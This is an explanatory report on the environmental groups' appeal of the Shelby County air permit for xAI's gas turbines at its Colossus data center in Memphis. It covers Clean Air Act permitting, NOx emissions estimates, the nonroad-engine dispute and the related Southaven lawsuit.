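# The challenge to xAI's gas-turbine permit in Memphis

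## The site, the permit and the board that heard the appeal

xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, trains its chatbot Grok at Colossus, a data center in southwest Memphis, Tennessee. For its first year the site ran partly on gas turbines that had no air permit. On 2 July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department (the Department), which issues air permits locally, allowed an affiliate of xAI to install and run 15 turbines there. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm, appealed two weeks later on behalf of the civil rights organization NAACP and a Memphis environmental justice group, Young, Gifted & Green. The appeal went to the Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board (the Board), which dismissed it on 15 December by 6 votes to 1, as the Memphis Flyer reported.

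The groups argued that the Department had no right to excuse the earlier turbines from permitting, and that by ignoring those turbines it had given the 15 new ones the wrong, laxer kind of permit. Both arguments depend on what was already at the site before July 2025.

### A data center ahead of its grid connection

xAI moved into a former Electrolux factory on Paul R. Lowry Road and began operating in June 2024, according to NAACP's *Elon Musk's xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025). The factory had a substation next door, but a small one for this purpose. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, gave the figures at a public meeting that August. Its slides, MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), show 8 megawatts (MW) available at once, 50 MW by 1 August, and 150 MW from a new substation in 2025. xAI might need 150 MW at peak times, WREG, a Memphis television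 station, reported that summer.

Raising xAI's supply from 50 MW to 150 MW required a new substation, $1.7 million of work on a transmission line, approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA, the federal power company that supplies MLGW), and a promise from xAI to use less power when the grid ran short, according to MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*. TVA's board approved the 150 MW on 7 November 2024 (WKMS, *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement*, 2024). Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 MLGW was still working to deliver the power and xAI was running temporary generators. The full 150 MW was available by 5 May, 142 MW of it through the new substation, according to MLGW (2025).

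The turbines made up for the missing grid power, but xAI went on to install far more than that required. In August 2024 SELC counted at least 18 turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 MW. By March 2025 aerial images showed 35, and thermal images from April showed nearly all of them giving off heat. SELC put the capacity of the 35 at more than 420 MW (Stephenson and Wadhwani, 2025, *NAACP, others appeal xAI turbine permits for Memphis data center*). Not all of that capacity was necessarily in use, since an operator may keep spares, but it was almost three times what the grid was delivering in May, which is hard to explain if the turbines were only a substitute for a late substation. xAI's demand had grown, and it had already asked MLGW for a second 150 MW. TVA's board voted in February 2026 to authorize up to 150 MW more for xAI (WHVO, *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major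 coal plants*), apparently in response to that request. The vote came two months after the Board had dismissed the appeal.

MLGW had no authority over the turbines because they stood on xAI's side of the electricity meter, so only the air regulators could oversee them.

### How the Clean Air Act reaches a county office

A local program carries out the federal Clean Air Act in Memphis under delegated authority. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for common pollutants and approves state and local plans to meet them. Tennessee law lets a city or county run its own program if the state's air board certifies it; Counsel Stack reproduces the statute. The local code largely repeats the state's rules with the names changed. The Town of Arlington's *Air Pollution Control Code*, a suburb's copy of the local code, replaces the state's chief air official with the county's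 Health Officer throughout. One of the state rules in the local code forbids anyone to start building a source of air pollution without a construction permit. Because EPA has approved the local plan, that rule is also federally enforceable.

The pollutants at the center of the case are nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that form when nitrogen and oxygen combine in the heat of a flame. They irritate the lungs, and in sunlight they react with organic vapors to make ozone, the main ingredient of smog, which aggravates asthma and bronchitis. Ozone readings in Memphis were above the national standard in every year from 2021 to 2023, before xAI came.

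Permits apply to a *stationary source*, which in ordinary cases means a fixed installation that emits air pollution. Mobile and portable engines can fall into a separate legal class, nonroad engines, which answer to federal engine standards and need no such permit. (The Department put xAI's temporary turbines in that class, and SELC disputed it.)

The kind of permit a stationary source needs depends on its *potential to emit*, which is the most it could emit in a year at full capacity, within any limits the authorities can enforce. This figure is calculated rather than measured, so a turbine that runs one week a year counts as if it ran all year unless an enforceable limit prevents that. Here a source is *major* if its potential to emit exceeds 250 tons a year of a pollutant, and *minor* otherwise.

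A new minor source needs an ordinary construction permit. A new major source needs a much more demanding one, which requires a study of the source's effect on the surrounding air and the use of *best available control technology* (BACT). BACT is an emission limit that the regulator sets case by case, based on the best controls achievable for that kind of plant. The operator must apply those controls for as long as the plant runs, as Earthjustice (2026), another environmental law group, explained in a later complaint against xAI. Once a site is major, a significant addition to it is a *major modification* and also needs the more demanding permit, even if it would have been minor on an empty lot. The Department's answer therefore depended on whether it treated the Electrolux site in 2025 as an empty lot.

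CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate, titled its January 2025 permit application as one for a "synthetic minor" source. This is a source whose equipment could emit enough to pass the major-source threshold, but whose owner accepts enforceable limits that keep emissions below it.

### Permit 01156-01PC

CTC Property holds the permit, construction permit 01156-01PC. (Tri-State Defender named xAI Operations LLC as the holder, but the Department's later notice lists CTC Property.) It covers 15 SMT-130 turbines made by Solar Turbines. In a report to Mississippi regulators about a later plant, xAI's consultant gave that model's output as 16.5 MW, which would put the total for the 15 at about 247 MW.

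Each turbine was to have selective catalytic reduction, in which the operator injects ammonia into the hot exhaust before it passes over a catalyst. The ammonia reacts with the NOx on the catalyst's surface, producing mostly nitrogen and water vapor. The Tri-State Defender reported a projected NOx level of 2 parts per million in the exhaust, compared with a federal limit of 25.

*xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025) quotes several of the permit's conditions. xAI had until 1 September 2025 to install and operate best available control technology (BACT). Minor sources don't have to use BACT, but xAI volunteered to; SELC called the voluntary version far less stringent than what other turbine sites must meet. The company must log the date, time and length of every startup, shutdown, malfunction and tuning session, and keep five years of maintenance records for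 the control equipment. Twice a year, starting by 31 December 2025, it must send the Department its records of fuel use, facility-wide emissions and any emissions over the limits. EPA or the Department can take enforcement action if xAI breaches the conditions. The permit expires on 2 January 2027.

Published accounts disagree about whether these are backup turbines. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the business association that championed the project, called them a "secondary emergency backup power source", and WREG and the Memphis Flyer also wrote of backup power. The NAACP (2025) said that the permit lets xAI run all 15 around the clock, every day. Belanger disagreed, citing a condition that allows at most 22 startups and 22 shutdowns a year, each lasting an hour or less, with a combined total of 110 hours.

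That condition does not limit running time. Startups matter because a catalyst works poorly until it is hot, so a turbine emits more NOx in its first minutes. A cap on startups restricts how often that happens and leaves the hours in between alone: with 22 starts a year, a turbine could run for more than two weeks at a stretch, all year round. (The 22 presumably applies to each turbine and the 110 hours to all 15 together. If the whole site had only 44 such events of an hour at most, it could never use up 110 hours.)

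None of the conditions that Belanger quoted caps the hours of operation, so on this point they fit the NAACP's reading better than the chamber's. "Backup" could sensibly mean power for periods of high demand, when xAI has agreed to draw less from the grid. MLGW expected these periods to last two to four hours, a few times a year. But xAI seems to have used the turbines for more than that. On 16 July 2025 it told WREG that the permitted turbines were operating. By the end of that summer they were powering Colossus together with TVA, according to Earthjustice's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter about the Mississippi plant that also covers the history of the Memphis site.

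In April 2026, CTC Property applied to convert the construction permit into an operating permit for 12 turbines instead of 15. The Shelby County Health Department announced in its *Public Notice* (2026) that it intended to approve the application.

### From the first complaint to the appeal

The first formal complaint came on 26 August 2024, about two months after xAI moved in. Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues (2024) sent the county's health officer a letter, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*, on behalf of four local groups. SELC's lawyers were among the signers. A records request had turned up no permit application for the address and no notes of any meeting about the project. A source close to xAI had told a newspaper that the company could run the turbines "by right for 364 days". The signers replied that no such exemption covers turbines of this size. They asked the Department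 to order xAI to shut the turbines down until it had a permit, as the Department had done with a cotton gin in 2021.

The Shelby County Health Department confirmed to The Daily Memphian that the temporary turbines had no air permit (*Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*). *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that xAI applied for one in the winter of 2024–25, about six months after it started running turbines. The Department opened the application to public comment in April 2025 and received more than 1,000 comments (Hardiman, 2025, *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit*). According to the Memphis Flyer, the Department told the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) that the temporary turbines had no bearing on an application for 15 permanent ones, and that it had no legal basis for refusing an otherwise lawful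 permit because of the pollution southwest Memphis already bore.

While the Department was still deciding, the NAACP prepared to go to court. The Clean Air Act lets private parties sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice. SELC sent xAI that notice on the NAACP's behalf on 17 June 2025, so the NAACP could not sue until the middle of August. SELC's satellite image of 1 July still showed at least 24 turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), but on 16 July, a month before the NAACP could sue, xAI said that it had decommissioned all the temporary ones. Earthjustice's history of the site mentions no lawsuit between the June notice and its account of the power supply at the end of that summer. WREG mistook the notice for a complaint when it reported in July that the coalition had already "filed suit".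 The NAACP did sue xAI in April 2026, but over the turbines in Mississippi.

SELC filed the appeal with the Board on 16 July, asking it to declare that large gas turbines can't qualify as nonroad engines and to vacate the permit. The Department defended its decision through the law firm Baker Donelson. CTC Property joined the defense, represented by Butler Snow and Vinson & Elkins.

### The Board and its rules

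The Department granted the permit, although some local reports say the Board did. The Board, which later reviewed the permit, is a separate body of unpaid members. The suburbs share the Board and have adopted the same air code. Under the version that Collierville, one of those suburbs, passed in 2002, which American Legal Publishing hosts, the Board has nine members. The mayors of Memphis and Shelby County jointly appoint eight, and the city council and the county commission must confirm them. The eight include an engineer who knows air pollution control, a physician, an attorney, an academic and a representative of industry, which may have no more than two seats. An association of local governments picks the ninth member to represent the suburbs. Members may not hold elective office or draw a government salary, with an exception for teachers and other school staff. The county's health director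 serves as the Board's secretary and keeps its records, so the Board is not completely separate from the Department.

The Board can grant variances from the code, decide appeals against the health director's decisions, and hear complaints that the director has failed to act. In enforcement cases it may affirm, modify or reverse what the Department did, according to the Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board's *Public Notice* (2026). Only someone whom a decision "uniquely" affects may appeal it. That is probably why SELC's filing, quoted in Wittenberg's *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines* (2025), described how the groups' members stayed indoors, wore masks and shut their windows to avoid the pollution. Witnesses testify under oath, and the parties may cross-examine them. The health director bears the burden of proof, so on paper the Department had to justify its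 permit. The losing party can ask a court to review the Board's final order.

An appellant has 15 days from notice of a decision to appeal, and SELC filed 14 days after the permit was issued. Collierville's version requires the Board to hold the hearing within 60 days of the filing, which would have meant mid-September 2025. The Board heard the case on 15 December, five months after SELC filed.

The delay should have mattered to xAI, because under the code an appeal suspends the disputed decision until the Board takes final action, except in the case of emergency orders. The same rule appears in Collierville's version of the code and in the older version that EPA approved in 1989 (EPA, *Air Pollution Control Board*, 2024). Stephenson and Wadhwani accordingly reported that the filing had in effect paused the permit. If so, CTC Property had no permit in force for its 15 turbines from 16 July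 to 15 December.

The pause did not stop the turbines. xAI said on the day of the filing that it was running them, and they were still supplying Colossus at the end of the summer, while the appeal was pending. The Department told WREG, which had asked about the appeal, that the Board was independent and that the Department did not set its hearing dates. In its published reply, the Department did not say whether xAI could keep running the turbines in the meantime.

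## What the turbines could emit, and what was measured

The two sides' pollution figures measure different things. SELC calculated what the turbines could emit, while xAI cited the limits in its permit and, later, the city's air samples. A large potential to emit doesn't show that the neighbors breathed worse air, and emissions could still have been large despite two days of clean samples.

### The earlier fleet

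In the appeal, SELC estimated that the 35 turbines xAI had at the peak had the potential to emit between 1,000 and 2,100 tons of NOx a year. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an online guide to the case documents, quotes the passage. Because the turbines had no permit, SELC had no emissions reports to work from. It counted the turbines in aerial and satellite images, identified the models, and multiplied the number of each model by an emission rate, assuming that every turbine ran at full output all year.

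The top of the range is twice the bottom, probably because a photograph can show a turbine's model but not how its operator has set it up. A turbine's NOx emissions depend on its burners and on whether the operator injects water to cool the flame. Running time is also hard to judge from a few flights. xAI had 35 turbines at the site for some months in early 2025, not a whole year, so neither end of the range is an estimate of what it released.

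Estimates of the turbines' emissions depend as much on their models as on their number. In August 2024 Pearson and colleagues estimated that the 18 turbines then at the site could emit about 130 tons of NOx a year, which would make them the county's ninth-largest source. Based on reports, they assumed that 14 of the turbines were 2.5 MW machines. The appeal lists what are apparently the same 14 as a 5.2 MW model, so the first estimate was probably too low.

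### The permitted turbines

The Department calculated that the 15 permitted turbines have the potential to emit 87.14 tons of NOx a year. *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* (De Chant, 2025) lists the permit's limits for any 12 months in a row: 87 tons of NOx, 94 of carbon monoxide, 85 of volatile organic compounds, 73 of particulates and 9.8 of formaldehyde.

Formaldehyde is a carcinogen, and 9.8 tons is just under the 10 tons a year of a single hazardous pollutant that makes a plant a major source under federal law. The two fleets can't be compared on formaldehyde in the same way, because the passage of the appeal that gives the earlier fleet's NOx range mentions only "substantial quantities of other pollutants".

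For NOx they can. Dividing by capacity takes out the difference in size:

| Turbines | Capacity | Potential NOx, tons a year | Tons per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier fleet at its peak (35) | about 420 MW | 1,000–2,100 | 2.4–5.0 |
| Permitted turbines (15) | about 247 MW | 87.14 | 0.35 |

Per megawatt, then, the earlier fleet could emit roughly 7 to 14 times as much. The catalysts account for more or less all of that. The permit holds the exhaust to 2 parts per million (ppm) of NOx. If emissions rise in proportion to that concentration, the earlier fleet's figures correspond to about 14 to 28 ppm, which is about what one would expect from turbines without a catalyst. None of the 35 turbines had the pollution controls that federal rules typically require, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *How come I can't breathe?*

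Two later studies of xAI's plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which runs some of the same turbine models, offer a check on SELC's rates. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compiled an inventory from emission factors for each model and compared some of those factors with tests of turbine exhaust. They reported 0.46 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour for turbines without catalysts and about 0.04 kg for those with catalysts. Over a year of continuous running, those rates equal about 4.4 and 0.4 tons per MW, close to the figures in the table.

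*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used satellite observations of the plume to estimate a rate twice as high, equivalent to about 9 tons a year per MW of installed capacity without catalysts. The gap is wider for the whole Southaven fleet. The inventory gives 216 kg an hour from April to July 2026, while the satellite estimate averages 870 kg an hour after February. Gas deliveries to the plant later that summer fit the lower figure better. Neither result suggests that SELC exaggerated its rates for Memphis, but neither can show how hard xAI ran the turbines there.

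### How many turbines were left in July 2025

*Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), reports that Memphis Mayor Paul Young said in April 2025 that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running, and that SELC's thermal images contradicted him. Young also gave a count of 21. SELC found 24 turbines in images from 1 July. The appeal says xAI was operating "at least 22" without a permit when the Department issued one on 2 July.

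The last two numbers are compatible, since 24 is a count of turbines at the site and 22 is a minimum for those in use. The mayor's 21 is harder to reconcile with them. xAI was apparently removing some turbines and installing others at the time, so accurate counts from different weeks could differ by several turbines.

At least 11 of the 22 turbines were not covered by the permit, and SELC estimated that those 11 could emit at least 560 tons a year. Tennessee Lookout (2025) reported a figure of 900 tons for all the turbines then on the property. *Permit for xAI's data center blatantly violates Clean Air Act, NAACP says* (Belanger, 2025) mistakenly attributes the 900 tons to the permitted turbines, but that is more than ten times what the permit allows them to emit.

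The other 11 turbines were presumably SMT-130s that the permit later covered. Subtracting 560 tons from 900 leaves about 340 tons for them, or roughly 31 tons each. With catalysts, a turbine of the same model has the potential to emit 5.8 tons.

In its appeal of 16 July, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) said that at least some of the temporary turbines remained at the site. The same day, xAI told WREG that it had decommissioned them all. Both statements could be true, because a turbine can be out of service and still be on the site. The images of 1 July were taken two weeks earlier, so they don't show whether the turbines were still there. The two sides now agree that the turbines are gone, but the date of removal is unclear. SELC says in its timeline only that xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after the NAACP's notice of 17 June.

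### The city's two days of tests

On 13 and 16 June 2025, a contractor hired by the City of Memphis sampled the air downtown, in Whitehaven and in Boxtown, a neighborhood near the data center. The contractor tested for ten pollutants, and the city announced that none was at a dangerous level (De Chant, 2025, *Air quality tests around xAI's Memphis data center raise questions*). The tests detected formaldehyde within the range expected for a city, according to TechCrunch. xAI welcomed the results as "independent third-party data", the Memphis Flyer reported.

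SELC called the analysis flawed, mainly because the contractor hadn't measured ozone, and also objected to where the equipment stood. The omission matters for judging whether the air was safe, since ozone was the pollutant Memphis was known to have too much of, but it matters much less for judging what the turbines did. Ozone takes time to form in sunlight, so a plume's contribution shows up downwind. Close to the stack, nitric oxide in fresh exhaust destroys ozone by reacting with it to form nitrogen dioxide (NO2), so a low ozone reading in Boxtown would have proved little.

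The larger weakness is that the sampling covered only two days. Sampler readings depend on the wind and on which turbines are running, so two days can easily miss the hours when pollution is highest. The city's own news release called the findings "only a snapshot in time", according to MLK50 (2025).

### Satellites, models and neighborhood monitors

TIME asked researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, to compare NO2 levels before and after June 2024, using satellite data from NASA and the European Space Agency. The average rose by 3%. Peak levels rose by 79% immediately around the data center and by 9% in Boxtown.

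This is the strongest evidence of a local effect at the Memphis site, but peaks come from a small share of the observations, so unusual weather can move them a lot. The satellites also measure NO2 in a column of air above the ground, not the concentration people breathe. And a before-and-after comparison can't by itself separate the effect of the turbines from that of traffic or wind. Qiang and colleagues dealt with that problem at Southaven by comparing the change there with changes at 655 other urban locations.

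A satellite could plausibly have detected emissions from the earlier Memphis fleet. Qiang and colleagues estimate their detection threshold at about 100 kg of NOx an hour in spring conditions, and SELC's range works out to about 104 to 218 kg an hour if all 35 turbines ran at full capacity. The permitted turbines would average 9 kg an hour at their limit, which is far below the threshold, so the method can't show whether xAI is complying with its Memphis permit.

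A University of Memphis study modelled the turbines' effect on Boxtown, 2.5 miles east of the plant, and Riverview, 6.8 miles northeast, with more reassuring results (The Mainstream, 2025). In the model, fine particles rose by about 1% from already high levels, and NO2, carbon monoxide and sulfur dioxide stayed below national standards. The researchers checked the model against satellite data and two days of monitoring in June 2025, apparently the city's. The monitoring could not detect trace amounts of benzene and several other compounds.

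A model like this depends on the emission rates put into it. Chunrong Jia, a professor at the university, had earlier concluded that the turbines posed no threat to local air quality, provided xAI's claims about them were accurate, according to The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality if company's claims are true*. Distance also matters. At Southaven, the NO2 increase had fallen by half about 2.4 miles from the turbines, roughly the distance from the Memphis plant to Boxtown. So the small effect in two neighborhoods in the Memphis model is compatible with the much larger peaks that the Tennessee researchers found right beside the site.

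Residents also set up their own monitors. *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed* (Stephenson, 2026) reports results from low-cost sensors in Boxtown, in Westwood/Whitehaven and across the state line in Southaven. From November 2025 to March 2026, the average level of fine particles was above the federal annual standard of 9 micrograms per cubic meter at all three, and above 15 in Westwood/Whitehaven. The Department objected that such sensors don't meet EPA's requirements. The researchers had tested theirs beside approved monitors for a month, which answers part of the objection, but four winter months of data can't establish an annual average. The project also started more than a year after the turbines did and had not yet traced the particles to their sources, so it shows that people there breathe bad air but not how much of the pollution comes from xAI.

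### Ozone and the regional monitors

On 5 June 2025 SELC petitioned EPA to redesignate the Memphis area as failing the federal ozone standard. To judge compliance, regulators take each monitor's fourth-highest daily reading of the year and average it over three years. SELC said that four of the area's five monitors were over the limit on that measure for 2022 to 2024, and that all five had been under it three years earlier.

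The petition is good evidence that Memphis has an ozone problem, but weak evidence that xAI caused it, because the turbines arrived in June 2024 and so ran for at most seven of the 36 months. The area's legal status also lags behind the readings. In March 2026 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *MS Air Quality Report 2025* (2026) still listed the whole state as meeting every federal air standard under EPA's existing designations. The Memphis metropolitan area extends into Mississippi, so EPA had evidently not granted the petition for that part of it.

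Regional monitors are poorly suited to judging a single plant. The ozone they record comes from vehicles, industry and vegetation over a wide area, so one plant's share can't be separated from the total. NO2 fades within a few miles, and the two nearest recently active NO2 monitors to the Southaven plant are 25 and 28 km away. Satellite data showed no detectable increase above either of them, while NO2 around the turbines rose by about half, so a monitor at that distance could have given normal readings throughout. According to Stephenson, South Memphis had gone more than a decade without a government monitoring site, and the Department planned to reopen one in June 2026.

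### What xAI said about its emissions

When the Department issued the permit, xAI said that its controls would make the plant "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country". The 2 ppm limit is strict, and the permitted turbines should be far cleaner than the ones they replaced. But the permit for xAI's permanent plant in Southaven sets the same limit, and Qiang and colleagues cite tests of seven turbines at a data center campus in Abilene, Texas, that emitted about half of what a 2 ppm limit implies. The Memphis turbines may also run below their limit, but showing that would take measurements from their stacks, and the permit does not require continuous monitoring of NOx, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*. If the catalysts work as they should, the permitted turbines' emissions would be very low for a gas plant, but xAI's claim that they would be the lowest is unproven.

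xAI also said that air quality had improved since the turbines came. The evidence near the site points slightly the other way: average NO2 rose by 3% in the Tennessee analysis and modelled fine particles by 1% in the Memphis one. The city's samples can't help, because the city took none before June 2024. Even if the air did improve across Memphis, that would say little about the turbines, since a mild summer or a cleaner vehicle fleet could hide what they added.

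xAI made a narrower claim as well, that the Department had found the project "does not contribute to an exceedance" of national standards, in the Memphis Flyer's report. That finding concerned only the 15 permitted turbines.

### Asthma and cancer

The NAACP said that neighborhoods in South Memphis have elevated asthma rates and cancer risks four times the national average. Both problems are older than the turbines. The area already led Tennessee in emergency visits for asthma when Wittenberg reported from there in May 2025. *Relationship of Racial Composition and Cancer Risks from Air Toxics Exposure*, a 2014 study, estimated that toxic air pollutants would cause 55 extra cancers per million people in the county over a lifetime, a rate above the 95th percentile for the country. The largest contributors to that risk were pollutants that form in the atmosphere, background levels and road traffic.

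The "four times" figure is also a modelled cancer risk from air pollution, not a count of patients, although Belanger's account of the appeal described it as "cancer rates". Cancers usually take many years to develop, so health records from 2025 could hardly show an effect from turbines that arrived in 2024.

Illness that predates the turbines is still relevant to the case, because people who already have asthma are more easily harmed by additional NOx. Daniel Cohan, an environmental engineer at Rice University, told Scientific American that dozens of turbines in one place can produce very high levels of NOx. So the groups had good reason to worry about the added pollution, but the local asthma and cancer figures aren't evidence that the turbines had made anyone ill.

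Qiang and colleagues estimate that each gigawatt of turbines without catalysts at Southaven causes about 3.4 premature deaths a year, through fine particles that form from NOx. If the same rate held in Memphis, running 420 MW of turbines, the peak size, for a full year would cause about 1.4 premature deaths. About half of the deaths in their model occur more than 150 km from the plant. The estimate leaves out the harms that people living beside the plant had most reason to fear, which are those from ozone and the direct effects of NO2, including childhood asthma.

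## The two legal arguments and the answers to them

SELC's claim that the Department issued the wrong type of permit depends on its other claim, that the temporary turbines were not nonroad engines. Emissions from nonroad engines don't count toward a site's total, so if the Department was right about the temporary turbines, the old Electrolux site had no existing emissions for permitting purposes, however many turbines were running there.

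### Whether a large turbine can be a nonroad engine

On 2 July 2025, in a document published alongside the permit, the Department set out its view that turbines on a site for less than a year need no permit. The document appears as the "Nonroad Engine Decision" in *Primary documents*, an online list of papers in the case. The Department's view matches the "364 days" claim of 2024, which Pearson and colleagues had guessed referred to the nonroad exemption.

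The one-year limit comes from EPA's regulations (40 CFR 1068.30). A nonroad engine can be one that drives a machine such as a bulldozer, or a portable one that runs in place, such as a generator on a trailer. A portable engine loses its nonroad status if it stays in one place for more than 12 months in a row. Without this limit, a company could run a generator on a trailer in the same place for decades and never need a permit.

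SELC argued that the 12-month test doesn't apply to large turbines, because the Clean Air Act's definition of a nonroad engine (42 U.S.C. 7550(10)) excludes engines that are subject to EPA's performance standards for new stationary sources. These standards are national emission limits for particular kinds of equipment, and one set covers turbines that burn at least 10 million Btu of fuel an hour. Under those standards, even a turbine mounted on a vehicle to make it portable is stationary unless it propels itself or is meant to move while it works. The smallest turbine at Colossus was rated at about 60 million Btu an hour, so all of xAI's turbines were subject to the standards and none could be a nonroad engine, even if it stayed for only a week.

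The argument doesn't depend on identifying the models correctly. A 2.5 MW turbine, the size Pearson and colleagues assumed for most of the fleet in 2024, produces 8.5 million Btu of electricity an hour. To stay under the threshold, it would have to convert 85% of its fuel's energy into power, and small turbines convert about 30%.

The Department answered that EPA had told it the turbines needed no permit. An official's advice can't change a definition that Congress wrote, though someone at EPA may well have given that advice, and a county office isn't reckless to follow the federal regulator.

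xAI's answer was that the law was unclear. The statute is certainly badly worded. It defines a nonroad engine as one that is not used in a motor vehicle, "or" that is not subject to the standards for stationary sources or for motor vehicles. Read literally, the "or" means that an engine has to meet only one of these conditions, and a turbine on a concrete pad meets the first. But so does every gas turbine in every power station in the country, and Congress can hardly have meant to exempt them all. EPA's regulation avoids the problem by excluding any engine that is subject to the standards for stationary sources.

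xAI has a better argument based on the word "stationary". The standards apply only to stationary turbines, and the Act does not treat nonroad engines as stationary sources. xAI could therefore argue that the standards don't cover portable turbines at all. Settling this from the statute alone would be circular, but the standards largely answer the argument because their definition of "stationary" expressly allows for turbines mounted on vehicles.

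The Department's reading would also have left xAI's turbines, as nonroad engines, with neither a permit nor a federal emission limit, because EPA had no engine standards for turbines like them. In the appeal, as quoted by Tennessee Lookout, SELC warned that companies could then run "any number of new polluting turbines at any time" without asking the Department.

Some of the turbines may have failed the Department's own test. Under EPA's regulation, when one engine replaces another at the same place and does the same job, their time there counts as one period. xAI's first turbines arrived in June 2024, and SELC's images still showed at least 24 turbines on 1 July 2025. Turbines added to the fleet would have started a new 12-month period, but replacements for the first ones would not.

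On the law as it stood in July 2025, then, SELC had much the better of the argument about nonroad engines.

### EPA's rule of January 2026

EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), which revised the standards SELC had relied on, took effect on 15 January 2026, a month after the Board dismissed the appeal. In it, EPA stated that it had historically treated portable turbines as stationary sources. That is hard to reconcile with the advice the Department said it had received, unless the official who gave it was mistaken or speaking informally.

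EPA also created a class with easier requirements for turbines in temporary use, which helps SELC's case. The class belongs to the standards for stationary sources, and EPA would have had no reason to create it if a short stay were enough to take a large turbine out of those standards. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, a press release from May 2026, went further and said EPA had confirmed that large gas turbines need construction and air permits. But the rule sets emission standards, so the duty to get a permit still follows from SELC's reasoning that a turbine under the standards can't be a nonroad engine and, without that exemption, is a stationary source like any other.

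The part of the rule most useful to xAI is an exemption for turbines that may later come under nonroad standards. If EPA writes such standards, the turbines they cover will no longer be subject to the standards for stationary sources, so the statute will no longer exclude them from the definition of a nonroad engine. SELC's argument would then fail for those turbines. The exemption also suggests that EPA thinks a turbine can be a nonroad engine, which somewhat supports xAI's claim that the law was unsettled. But the exemption can't excuse what xAI did in 2024 and 2025, when no nonroad standards covered the turbines.

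EPA does not appear to have proposed any nonroad standards since. *Coming Soon*, an undated notice from the Environmental Defense Fund, predicts a proposal to weaken the pollution limits for data-center turbines, but weaker limits would not be nonroad standards. In July 2026, EPA (2026) corrected what it described as inadvertent technical and typographical errors in the January rule. If that description is accurate, the correction does not affect either side's argument.

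The new standards apply only to turbines whose construction, modification or reconstruction began after 13 December 2024. At least 18 turbines were at Colossus by August 2024, so they fell under the older standards, which had no special class for temporary use. In a letter published by the Environmental Defense Fund, four environmental groups, including the Sierra Club, petitioned EPA to reconsider and strengthen the new rule.

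### The federal suit over Southaven

The same question reached a federal court over xAI's later plant in Southaven, Mississippi. On 14 April 2026, the NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech (*NAACP v. X.AI Corp.*), alleging that the companies had installed and run 27 turbines there without a permit. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, the plant has the potential to emit more than 1,700 tons of NOx a year.

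Mississippi's environmental regulator had taken nearly the same position as the Department in Memphis. It considered the turbines exempt because they were "mobile" and would stay for less than a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center*. The plaintiffs replied that a state agency can't exempt a source that the Clean Air Act covers. In a brief asking the court to stop the turbines while the case continued, Earthjustice pointed out that state plans must be at least as strict as the federal template. The plaintiffs also disputed that the turbines were "mobile", saying that each one weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long (Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026)).

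Judge Debra Brown issued two orders in October 2026. The federal government had asked to join the case and end it, citing its authority over enforcement and national security. In the order of 19 October, the judge held that EPA's administrator could join but could not have the suit dismissed over the plaintiffs' objection (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). That order does not affect what counts as a nonroad engine. The government's request also does not show that EPA had abandoned its January statement about portable turbines, because the grounds for the request concerned who may enforce the Act.

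The order of 30 October, which denied xAI's motion to dismiss, comes closer to the Memphis dispute. xAI had argued that the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue under the Act, and that such suits are unconstitutional. The judge rejected all three arguments. She wrote that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources' under Mississippi's SIP", meaning the state's federally approved air plan (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026)).

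The judge did not find that xAI had broken the law. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether the case can go ahead on them. The plaintiffs still have to prove those facts, and xAI can contest them. But whether a turbine is a mobile source under the state plan is largely a question of law, so xAI will probably struggle to reopen that question before the same judge.

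The order doesn't bind the Board or a court in Tennessee. It also interprets Mississippi's plan, whereas the Memphis appeal depended on the federal definition of a nonroad engine. Still, xAI's defense in Southaven resembled the Department's in Memphis, and it failed the first time a federal judge ruled on it.

### Whether the permit was of the wrong type

SELC's argument about the permit is mostly a comparison of the permitted turbines' NOx emissions with two thresholds. The turbines' 87.14 tons a year are far below the 250-ton threshold for a new source. But at a site that is already a major source, an increase of 40 tons a year is significant under EPA's rules for state permit programs (40 CFR 51.166), and 87.14 tons is more than twice that.

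NOx is not the only pollutant for which this matters. Once a site is major for one pollutant, the stricter review applies to every regulated pollutant that increases significantly. The permit's limits compare with the federal thresholds as follows, in tons a year:

| Pollutant | Permit limit | Threshold for a new major source | Significant increase at a major source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOx | 87 | 250 | 40 |
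| Volatile organic compounds | 85 | 250 | 40 |
| Particulates | 73 | 250 | 25 |
| Carbon monoxide | 94 | 250 | 100 |

Only carbon monoxide stays below the lower threshold. (For fine particles the threshold is lower still, at 10 tons.)

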